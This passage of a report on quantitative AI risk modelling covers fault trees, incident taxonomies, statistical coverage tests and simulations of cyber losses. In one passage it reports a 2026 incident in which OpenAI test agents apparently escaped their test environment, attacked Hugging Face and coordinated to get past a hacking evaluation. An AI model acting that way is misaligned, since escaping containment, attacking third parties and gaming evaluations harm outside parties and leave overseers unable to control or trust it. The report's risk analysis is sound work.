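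The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as paying money the firm doesn't owe, and then draws the control structure. In the retailer's case, managers set the rules for the assistant, the assistant sends instructions to the payment system, and the order database sends information back. Next, the analyst considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe. The assistant might fail to issue a refund that is due, or issue one that isn't. It might issue a refund at the wrong time, such as before the goods come back. If it repays a customer in instalments, it might stop too soon or carry on too long.

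The fourth step is to explain how each of these could happen. Suppose the order database takes an hour to record a refund. If a customer asks again within that hour, the database still shows no refund, so the assistant pays a second time. The database, the assistant and the payment system have all worked as designed, and the customer may be honest.

An analyst can find this scenario without a taxonomy of threats but needs an accurate diagram, because STPA tends to miss whatever the diagram leaves out. If the diagram omits the price feed, the analyst won't find the weekend of mistaken prices. STPA also produces no probabilities, so somebody still has to estimate how often customers ask twice within an hour.

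### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one initiating event and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Suppose that a faulty update like the one behind the weekend of mistaken prices arrives once in five years, on a Friday. An automatic price check catches it 80% of the time. If the check fails, staff notice the same evening in half of the cases, and otherwise nobody notices until Monday. With illustrative losses, the tree has three endings:

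| Price check | Staff | Times a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the error | Not needed | 0.16 | $0 |
| Misses it | Notice the same evening | 0.02 | $10,000 |
| Misses it | Notice on Monday | 0.02 | $150,000 |

The expected loss is $3,200 a year, nearly all of it from the last row. The retailer can also use the tree to decide where to spend money. An alarm that always woke somebody on Friday evening would cut the expected loss to $400.

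A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst picks a harm and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one will do. SaferAI's modellers give a simple case. To succeed, an attacker must get into a firm's systems AND run malicious code there. The attacker can get in by deceiving an employee OR by exploiting a flaw in software that faces the internet. Suppose these two routes work 30% and 20% of the time, independently, and that running the code works half the time once the attacker is in:

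P(gets in) = 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

P(attack succeeds) = 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22

If AI-written messages raise the success rate of deception from 30% to 50%, the chance of getting in rises to 60% and the chance of a successful attack to 30%. The tree therefore converts a claim about AI's ability to write more convincing messages into an estimate of how often attacks harm firms.

Event trees and fault trees both produce scenarios that are nearly ready for a loss model, because the steps are in order and each has a place for a number. But each tree covers only the starting point that someone chose, which is an initiating event for an event tree and a harm for a fault tree. In a fault tree, any route to the harm that the analyst forgot, such as a bribed employee, also has a probability of zero. The usual remedy is a leak term, a small probability for causes that the tree doesn't list. SaferAI's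 modellers acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an advanced AI system may fail in ways that no one has included in a fault tree. Fault trees work well for pumps and valves because engineers already know how these fail. They compare modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The objection is strongest for systems that can act and plan freely. A fault tree is much easier to draw for a customer service assistant with a $500 cap on refunds, enforced outside the model.

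### Asking a language model

A language model can produce a hundred scenarios in minutes, but their quality is uncertain. *From Output to Process* (Morozumi and Hayashi, 2025) asked 23 language models to each list 25 possible incidents for CrossConnect, an AI system that had paired up 28 participants in a project run with a television broadcaster. The prompt described the system, its data and its users in detail and asked for specific situations instead of generic warnings. Each model did the task three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios in total.

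One expert assessed all the models' lists, partly by a "hit rate" based on incidents that had occurred. The models differed significantly, and fluent writing did not indicate quality. Morozumi and Hayashi found that the better lists appeared to come from models that worked systematically from the top down, as a human expert would, while less structured approaches gave generic warnings or ones that did not fit the system. Their advice not to assume that any leading model will do seems sound. Their explanation is less secure, because they inferred how a model had reasoned from how specific its scenarios were. The study also covers only one small system and relies on one person's assessment.

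Aviation has a richer record to draw on. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that generates hazard scenarios from reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An analyst can request, for example, a scenario in which an airliner is damaged on final approach in clear weather. HaGen produces contributing factors and a narrative, with evidence the analyst can review. Its developers want the results to support experts, who should check them.

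To measure realism, the developers compared each generated scenario with the closest real report among those they had set aside for testing. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of factors that two cases share by the number that appear in either. If a scenario and a report contain ten different factors in total and share six of them, the score is 0.6. This is a sensible way to catch nonsense, but the developers also want novel scenarios, and a good scenario that resembles no past report would score badly.

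*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). For each of its 16 subcategories of risk, experts write seven complete scenarios as examples, and a language model expands these into 100 candidates. Model scoring and fixed rules then reduce the candidates to 60. Including the experts' examples, there are 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in total. Here the taxonomy does come first, which keeps the model on topic but also means it can't suggest new subcategories.

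None of these measures shows how a model's list would compare with an expert's. A hit rate measures how well the models predicted known incidents, and similarity to a past report shows that a scenario is believable. To compare the lists, researchers would have to give experts and models the same description of a system and count the scenarios each found that the other missed. If a model found 18 of an expert's 20 scenarios and added five good ones, the retailer could use it for much of the first draft, but would still need the expert if the two missing scenarios were the most expensive.

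### Many scenarios or detailed ones

An analyst with a fixed budget can develop many rough scenarios or a few detailed ones. Detail makes estimation easier, since an expert can judge one step of an attack more readily than the whole, and it shows which step a defender should block. But SaferAI's modellers point out that splitting a step into parts forces the modeller to name particular routes and leave out others. An expert who answers the broader question, "Will the attacker get in?", may allow for those other routes without naming them. Adding detail to a scenario can therefore cause it to omit possible attacks, just as a set of scenarios can.

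Murray and colleagues modelled each attack as at most 14 steps, taken from the categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, and did not model alternative paths through them. They decided against drawing a full tree of an attack on a particular network because one network would not represent all the others, there is little data at that level, and the experts would have had too many numbers to estimate.

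Even so, a single model can take its experts up to a month of part-time work, and the team ran a full human study of AI's effects for only one of the nine scenarios. At a month each, one panel would need more than 46 years to model all 560 combinations.

Rough scenarios take less work to produce, so a firm can consider far more of them, but their uses are limited. If the chance of a $2 million loss lies somewhere between 1% and 10% a year, the expected loss lies between $20,000 and $200,000 a year. That range is precise enough to list the scenario for closer study, but not to set a reserve. A firm can compromise by scoring many scenarios in bands and modelling the worst in detail, but it will then never reconsider a scenario that scores too low in the first round.

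The compromise also leaves AI's total effect on cyber risk unknown. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimates more accurate. In one scenario, for instance, criminals steal and sell passwords. The buyers could use these for many purposes, but the team modelled only ransomware. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know its total effect on cyber risk, and the team accepts that estimating this would take many more than nine risk models.

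## How can a taxonomy or scenario set be checked?

Huwyler, who asked for a "valid" taxonomy, tested the nine domains against 133 incidents that appeared in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. The database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses, drawn mostly from news articles. Huwyler placed every incident in the taxonomy, with 81 under Misuse, 36 under Unreliable Outputs and 7 under Supply Chain. The paper gives no breakdown of the other nine incidents.

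The paper describes the test twice, and the descriptions do not match. In the methods section, the incidents run from 2019 to 2025, and the most common failures are Unreliable Outputs and Biases. In the results section, the incidents cover less than six months, and Misuse is the most common. The number of threats in the taxonomy also changes, from 52 to 53. These inconsistencies may only be left over from an earlier draft. A bigger problem is that Huwyler had already used the AI Incident Database to decide which threats the taxonomy should prioritise, so the same database can't validate it. The person who designed the categories apparently also sorted the incidents into them, since the paper doesn't mention an independent coder who sorted the same incidents without seeing the first set of answers.

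### No misfits in 133

Suppose, generously, that the incidents were a random sample of everything similar that goes wrong with AI, and let q be the share of such incidents that would not fit. The chance of drawing 133 without a misfit is (1 − q)¹³³. If q were 5%, that chance would be about 0.1%, so a misfit rate of 5% is hard to believe. If q were 1%, it would be 26%, so a rate of 1% is quite compatible with a perfect score. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

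(1 − q)¹³³ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 2.2%

The 95% upper bound on the share of misfits is therefore about 2.2%. For a librarian that would be a fine result. In a loss model, however, each incident counts according to its cost, and the incidents without a category may be the strange and expensive ones. If they cost 100 times as much each as the rest, their share of the expected loss would be:

(0.022 × 100) / (0.022 × 100 + 0.978 × 1) ≈ 69%

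A factor of 100 is not far-fetched, since the retailer's average leak of customer records costs about 200 times as much as an undeserved refund. The true share of misfits may be zero, but finding none in 133 incidents is compatible with a taxonomy that covers all of the expected loss and with one that covers less than a third of it. Lowering the upper bound on the share of misfits to 0.1% would take about 3,000 incidents without a misfit, and even then misfits that cost 100 times as much as other incidents could make up 9% of the expected loss.

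### Which incidents reach a database

The 133 incidents were not a random sample. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes entry into an incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to meet its definition of an incident. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily passes all these stages, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably never appears in the database. Incidents matching the retailer's scenarios would be recorded just as unevenly. A prankster will post screenshots publicly, whereas a competitor who has extracted the pricing rules will keep quiet, and the retailer may never find out.

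The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to read. The OECD's automated monitor is larger, with 9,218 incidents compared with the database's 1,460, but it can count one event several times because articles that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries.

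Neither collection is a good source of frequencies. As a trial, Mengesha and colleagues used usage figures and OpenAI's data to estimate how many conversations with US users involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They estimated about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the risk in each conversation fell by almost half even though the number of entries rose sixfold. The estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would bring them close to the database's counts.

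Specialised collections have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and one research site supplies its largest block of records. The registry counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it has.

Huwyler attributes the low counts for Biases and Drift to firms not disclosing such failures. That is probably right, but the undisclosed incidents could also include some that fit none of the nine domains.

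### Why full coverage is easy

A perfect score means less when a taxonomy's categories are broad. A taxonomy with one category, "things that go wrong with AI", would also have scored 133 out of 133, but it would be useless for estimating losses because nobody could give that category a sensible frequency or range of costs. Huwyler's categories are narrower, but Misuse alone covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes".

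A coverage test is informative only if the coder can answer "none of these". Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, allowed that answer when they used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate categories for the OWASP list. The models left 2,394 incidents, or 36%, outside all 20. Many of these involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, so they do not count against a list of language-model risks. The study also used a classifier that never assigned the label "out of scope". It would have scored 100% on coverage, even though about 38% of the 1,200 incidents that a human reviewer had checked belonged nowhere on the list.

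Incidents can also be filed under the wrong category. Lambros and Wilson found that 93% of the incidents filed under prompt injection belonged there, compared with 13% of those filed under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", a narrow class of attacks on the numerical form in which AI systems store text.

Some reports contain too little detail to classify. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and accepted only reports with enough detail to code, but they still could not assign a category of harm to the child in 112 cases (8.4%). At that rate, about 11 of Huwyler's 133 cases would have had no clear category. The rate may not carry over because Huwyler's categories are different, but it is surprising that there were no doubtful cases.

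### Would two people sort the incidents alike?

Firms can pool their incident counts only if their staff sort incidents in the same way. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one category is very large. Two people who assigned incidents at random in Huwyler's proportions would agree about 45% of the time, mainly because both would often choose Misuse. Coders who agreed on 80% of incidents would therefore have a kappa of only 0.64.

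Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded a random sample of 150 of their incidents. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. By convention, a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. They had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, which matters to anyone estimating how often people attack a system.

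Other results come from very small samples. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the authors tagged five incidents, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its author and an outside engineer, but on only 20 incidents. Even if those 20 were a random sample, perfect agreement would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 14%. When Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, they reproduced only 26% of the labels.

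Coders can disagree when a taxonomy mixes causes with harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that sort incidents by why they happened from those that sort them by the harm they did. Huwyler's list contains both, since Poisoning is a cause and Biases includes "Allocational Harm". If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, one coder may record a hallucination and another a legal liability. The two coders in *Evaluation Blindness* faced this choice and both went by the consequence, but another coder might have gone by the cause.

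Small disagreements about classification can greatly change a loss estimate. Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents at firms like the retailer into leaks, at $410,000 each, and undeserved refunds, at $2,000 each. In ten of the incidents, a fraudster extracted another customer's order details from the assistant and used them to claim a refund. One analyst classifies these as leaks and counts 20 leaks in all, while the other classifies them as refunds and counts 10 leaks. The analysts agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, with a kappa of about 0.62, but the first estimates an average loss of $83,600 per incident and the second $42,800.

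### When to stop adding categories

Taxonomy builders also need a way to decide when they have finished. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that 30 did not identify their method. They suggest alternating between real cases and theory until certain conditions hold. The builder should have examined every case or a representative sample, and the last round should not have added, merged or split anything. Every category should contain at least one case, and each case should fit exactly one category within each dimension of the taxonomy. The builder must also judge whether the result is concise, comprehensive and easy to extend, among other qualities.

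Huwyler reports no stopping rule of this kind, and the taxonomy would fail at least one of the conditions because the theft of customer records fits several entries. In the test, the six domains without published counts had nine incidents across their 36 entries. If each incident was assigned to one entry, at least 27 of the taxonomy's 53 entries had no incidents.

In a list of risks, though, empty categories are acceptable. Nickerson and colleagues advise builders to find a case for an empty category or remove it. An analyst who followed that advice would remove every risk that has not yet occurred, including the ones that most need attention.

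The condition that a new round should add nothing is more useful, but it depends on where the builder looks. A team that reads only security papers will stop finding new categories long before it runs out of risks. The condition is also hard to apply. Every update to the MIT AI Risk Repository has added entries, but the entries overlap, so readers can't tell from the totals how many of the dangers were new.

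Nickerson and colleagues aim for a useful taxonomy and do not claim that their method leads to a correct one. They concede that the only sure evidence of usefulness is that other people use the taxonomy. Eight years later, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) found in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* that researchers still applied the method inconsistently and needed more guidance on evaluating the results.

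### Incidents that came later

In a fairer version of Huwyler's test, outsiders would sort new incidents using a taxonomy that was frozen before those incidents happened. A taxonomy can fail such a test badly. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) took an existing taxonomy of mitigations (the steps that organisations take in response to AI incidents) and applied it to a new set of reports. Of the 23,994 labels assigned, 9,629 (40%) needed subcategories that the taxonomy lacked.

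A scenario set should be tested the same way, though it is less likely to pass. Suppose the retailer collects 20 later incidents from similar firms. All 20 might fit Huwyler's nine domains, while only 11 match any of the four rows in the retailer's model. The taxonomy would then cover 100% of the incidents and the model only 55%. Safety engineers have made similar measurements. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites experiments in which HAZOP, a structured team review of how a system could deviate from its design, identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports.

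New dangers are slow to show up in later incidents. In Lambros and Wilson's study, security experts ranked poisoning an AI agent's long-term memory fourth among the 20 risks, but it ranked sixteenth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson attribute the gap to the threat being too new to have much of a public record.

An event in July 2026 is a harder case for Huwyler's taxonomy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), several models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review found that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that agents had been exchanging messages about how to get past a hacking evaluation.

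None of the nine domains describes this well. The entries under Misuse, such as jailbreaking and deepfakes, involve people who abuse an AI system, but here the agents were the attackers. Unreliable Outputs covers false or illogical answers, but these agents were effective. Supply Chain might suit a retailer that had downloaded a model from Hugging Face and feared tampering, but tampering would be a possible consequence of the break-in, not the break-in itself.

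A coder could still stretch Misuse to cover the event, because the definition includes "unintended" purposes. Another could leave the event out, because Huwyler's test included only production systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. Either choice would preserve the taxonomy's perfect score without improving the loss model. Under Misuse, the event would be counted in the frequency of attacks by people, and the loss model would wrongly include it among the events that safeguards against malicious users can prevent.

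Eight months after Huwyler published the taxonomy, a major incident had no category that would help anyone estimate its frequency or cost. This is one case, chosen because it is awkward for the taxonomy, so it can't show what share of incidents the taxonomy misses.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a sample has missed. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces one method to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The idea is that if many kinds of event have turned up only once, more kinds are probably still to come. The Good–Turing estimate, in the form given by *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), is:

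Share of future incidents of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / incidents in the sample

Suppose the retailer and its competitors pool 100 incidents and sort them into 12 kinds, five of which occurred only once. They would then estimate a 5% chance (5/100) that the next incident will be of a kind none of them has seen. If only one kind had occurred once, the estimate would be 1%.

The coders must be free to create new kinds as they go. If they have to use Huwyler's nine domains, the method can only estimate the share of incidents that will fall in domains still empty. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort the incidents. It drops to zero if they merge the five rare kinds into one called "other manipulation", because no kind has then occurred exactly once, and it rises to 100% if they treat every incident as unique. For a loss model, it makes sense to group incidents when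 one frequency and one range of losses would serve for all of them.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) sets out the other main assumption, that the sample consists of independent draws from a single distribution. AI incidents are not independent, because one news story sends reporters looking for similar cases, and their distribution is not stable, because next year's assistants will fail in different ways from this year's. The method suits software testing better, because the tester controls how the inputs are generated. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of behaviour. The retailer could do the same by running its assistant through thousands of simulated conversations and classifying the failures, although simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

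Capture–recapture works on lists instead of incidents. Ecologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. With two teams that draw up lists of scenarios separately, the formula is:

Estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

If the retailer's security team finds 12 scenarios, an outside consultant finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing.

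Caseley and colleagues tried this on a British defence project for which two contractors had each prepared a list of hazards. Halfway through, the contractors had identified 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. They had found 56 between them, and the formula gave an estimated total of 67.5. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, so they had found 46 between them and the estimated total was about 47. Some of the hazards they missed were basic, such as excessive vibration for one contractor and inadequate ventilation for the other.

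*A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* lists the method's assumptions for epidemiologists, and they are demanding. The analyst must match the cases correctly, the population must not change, the sources must be independent, and every case must be equally likely to appear in a given source.

Matching is harder with scenarios than with patients. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two similar groups of staff examined the same blood-thinning service using different methods. One group found 61 risks and the other 72, and fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Two researchers compared the lists and at first agreed only moderately on which risks matched, with a kappa of 0.48. The paper did not apply the capture–recapture formula, which would give a total of about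 146 risks if 30 matched and about 220 if 20 matched.

Independence is even harder to achieve for AI, because everyone consults the same few lists. Suppose the retailer's team and its consultant both start from the OWASP Top 10 and list 12 and 10 scenarios, nine of which are the same. The formula now gives a total of 13.3, and they have found 13, so the set looks almost complete. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* confirms that this kind of dependence makes the estimate too low, and recommends using at least three sources. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* notes that, in software inspection, capture–recapture can also produce estimates that are far too high or far too low. The estimate also doesn't account for scenarios that neither team could have imagined.

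If two teams carefully list scenarios and their lists overlap little, there is therefore good reason to look for more scenarios. High overlap is reassuring only if the teams used different sources and methods.

### From a good list to a true estimate

Even a complete list can lead to a bad estimate. At the end of the defence project, the two contractors had 35 hazards in common but gave the same severity to only 23 of them. Caseley and colleagues found two hazards that one contractor considered negligible and the other catastrophic. Differences between the designs explained most of the larger disagreements, but nobody could have discovered them by checking the lists for completeness. The tests bear on three separate matters:

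| Test | Completeness | Usefulness for estimation | Truth of the loss estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting past incidents | Limits the share of similar reported incidents that do not fit | Little, if categories are broad | None |
| Independent coders | None | Shows whether different people's counts are comparable | None |
| Stopping rules | Show that the sources consulted offer nothing new | Can remove duplicates and overlaps | None |
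| Later incidents | Can reveal gaps but can't rule them out | Show whether the model's rows match real events | Some, if frequencies and costs are known |
| Good–Turing | Estimates the share of incidents of unseen kinds | Suggests a frequency for an "other" row | None, because the cost remains unknown |
| Capture–recapture | Estimates the number of missing scenarios | Suggests whether to keep looking | None |

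Checking a loss estimate requires comparing it with actual losses. The retailer's model gives a 90% chance of a year without a leak of customer records. If leaks were twice as likely, that chance would still be 80%, so one year without a leak is weak evidence for either figure. But if 200 such retailers pooled their incident records and found 40 leaks in a year instead of the expected 20, they would know that the 10% estimate for a leak was too low.

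They would also need to know what each leak had cost, which public databases rarely record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed in filings to the US financial regulator. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had caused no loss or an unreported one.

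## How do scenarios become a distribution of losses?

Once the retailer has given each of its four scenarios a frequency and a range of losses, a computer can turn them into a distribution in a few seconds. The usual procedure is:

1. For each scenario, draw a random number of events for one year.
2. For each event, draw a random loss.
3. Add up the losses to get the total for the year.
4. Repeat the first three steps many thousands of times.
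5. Sort the yearly totals and read off the mean, the VaR and the exceedance curve.

The number of events usually comes from a Poisson distribution, which suits events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a scenario happens λ times a year on average, the chance of exactly k events in a year is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

For the leak of customer records, λ is 0.1, which gives a 90.5% chance of no leak, a 9% chance of one and a 0.5% chance of two or more. The earlier hand calculation did not allow for a second leak.

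Suppose that leaks vary in cost as before and, for simplicity, that every other event costs its average. One simulated year might contain seven undeserved refunds and one prank, for a total of $34,000. The next might contain five refunds and a $500,000 leak, for a total of $510,000. Over a very large number of years, the results settle down:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean yearly loss | $78,000 |
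| Median yearly loss | $20,000 |
| 95% VaR | $336,000 |
| Chance of losing $100,000 or more | 14% |
| Chance of losing $500,000 or more | 4% |
| Chance of losing $2 million or more | 1% |

The mean is almost four times the median because a few terrible years pull it up.

The number of runs matters most for rare losses. A simulation of 1,000 years would contain about ten with a $2 million loss, but it could easily contain seven or thirteen by chance. A simulation of 100,000 years would contain about 1,000, give or take 30. More runs reduce this noise, but they can't correct errors in the retailer's frequency estimate or in the assumption about how events arrive. If a customer posts the refund trick online, dozens of others may try it in the same week, and the analyst will need a distribution with more spread than the Poisson.

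ThreatFinderAI (2024) was an early tool of this kind for AI systems. It helps users list a system's assets, the threats to them and possible countermeasures, and then quantify the remaining risk.

None of the five steps uses a category. The retailer would get the same distribution whether it had found its four scenarios with Huwyler's taxonomy, with a control diagram or by accident. A taxonomy can affect the result only by changing which scenarios and numbers the retailer enters.

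### A ransomware model from start to finish

SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks show where such numbers come from when nobody has a good record of losses. Each model has the same four factors:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first three factors together give the frequency, and the last gives the severity. The modellers separate the four factors because AI could affect each one differently. It might draw in new criminals, let each of them attack more often, make an attempt more likely to succeed, or increase the damage.

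Murray and colleagues publish one model in full. In it, a gang of about ten criminals exploits a flaw in the internet-facing software of a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang steals the firm's data, locks its files and demands a ransom. The modellers began with a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
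|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The average ransom is low because the modellers assumed that only 30% of victims pay. Those who do pay about $550,000.

No register of ransomware gangs exists, so the modellers reached the figure of ten gangs through a chain of assumptions. They estimated that there are about 700 criminal affiliates (individuals or groups that rent ransomware from its developers) worldwide and assumed that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs target firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal data and lock files, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw. The second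 40% is particularly doubtful, because the published figures the modellers found for related shares ranged from 30% to 96%. Using 30% would give 7 gangs, and using 96% would give 22.

The chance of success has the most detailed treatment. The modellers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and dropped any whose failure would not stop the attack or whose effect they had already counted elsewhere. They treated two early stages as certain to succeed, which left nine that can fail. Each estimate assumes that the attacker has completed the previous stage, so the modellers can multiply them:

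P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(s₉ given s₈)

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

Every stage has at least an even chance of working, yet only about one attempt in sixteen succeeds. This overall probability depends on which stages the modellers include as well as on the probability they give each one. Had they kept "evading the defences" as a separate stage with a 70% chance, they would have cut the expected loss by 30%, even though several of the other stages already allow for detection. A taxonomy is useful here within a single scenario, as a checklist of stages.

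When a stage can be completed in more than one way, the model needs a gate to combine the routes. Fault trees use AND when the attacker needs every route and OR when any one is enough. SaferAI's modellers add a third gate, CHOICE, for cases where taking one route rules out the others. In the earlier fault tree, an attacker could get in by deceiving an employee (30%) or exploiting a software flaw (20%). An attacker who can try both gets in 44% of the time, compared with 25% for one who must pick a single route and picks each equally often.

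Multiplying the most likely values for the ransomware model gives:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That corresponds to 128 successful attacks a year worldwide.

### From best guesses to distributions

The $102 million leaves out the ranges in the table. To include them, the modellers fit a distribution to each estimate. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of gangs they use the PERT distribution, a form of the beta distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

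μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If, for simplicity, we treat 1 and 40 as the lowest and highest possible numbers of gangs, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. The best guess is ten, but the expected loss is 35% higher than the simple multiplication gives, because the number of gangs could be much further above ten than below it.

Each run of the simulation then draws one value for every factor and multiplies them. When several experts have given estimates, the modellers choose one expert at random for each run and use only that expert's values. Suppose one expert estimates 5 gangs and a 2% chance of success, and another estimates 20 gangs and a 10% chance. With 200 attempts per gang each year and $0.8 million in damage per success, the first expects a loss of $16 million a year and the second $320 million, an average of $168 million. If the computer instead chose an expert separately for each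 factor, the average would fall to $120 million, because half of the runs would combine one expert's number of gangs with the other's chance of success, aיcombination neither expert believes in.

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, the simulated loss from this one scenario has a most likely value of about $103 million a year. The 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. The $103 million can't be compared with the earlier $102 million to judge AI's effect, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Murray and colleagues compare means instead, and on that measure AI raises the risk in this scenario.

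### What the spread measures

The range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs. Each run assumes that one particular set of inputs is correct and calculates the average yearly loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* states that all the randomness comes from uncertainty about parameters and none from variation between outcomes, so the range doesn't show how much losses would differ between good and bad years.

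The retailer's leak scenario shows the difference. Suppose again that the retailer can't choose between frequencies of 2%, 8% and 20% a year. A simulation of SaferAI's kind would multiply each by the average cost of a leak, $410,000:

| Frequency | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|
| 2% | $8,200 |
| 8% | $32,800 |
| 20% | $82,000 |

The highest figure in this distribution is $82,000, so the 95th and 99th percentiles are both $82,000. In any actual year, though, the retailer will lose either nothing or at least $100,000 to leaks, so it can never lose $82,000, and it has a 1% chance of losing $2 million. A finance director who mistook the 99th percentile for the 99% VaR would set aside $82,000 instead of the correct $500,000.

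An analyst can capture both kinds of spread by running a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws a plausible set of frequencies and costs, and the inner loop simulates many years with that set. SaferAI's modellers left this out to keep their method simple, but they list it as a possible extension.

The omission probably matters little for their ransomware model. If 128 attacks succeed in an average year, chance alone would usually move the count by about 11 in either direction, which is small compared with a 200-fold range. It matters far more for state attacks on large electricity companies, which might cause no losses for decades and then billions in a day.

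The distinction also limits what a regulator can learn from the models. According to the abstract of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the methodology supports claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". But a single loop supports only the claim that one can be X% confident that the *average* annual damage exceeds $Y. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer the first kind of claim. They also recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate an average.

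### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The baseline draws on crime statistics, case studies and industry surveys. No such record exists for uplift, the increase in risk from attackers' use of AI, so the modellers asked experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

The experts estimated how criminal attacks would change with an AI system's performance on two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, such as the number of gangs making this kind of attack or how often a given stage succeeds, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. For each task, they estimated the factor's value if that task were the hardest an AI system could do reliably. With ten factors and five tasks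 per factor, each expert gave 50 estimates, each with a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

Some factors have little to do with either benchmark. The modellers linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that ransoms probably depend very little on such skills. Several experts also found it hard to infer from the benchmarks whether an AI system would help negotiate with a victim.

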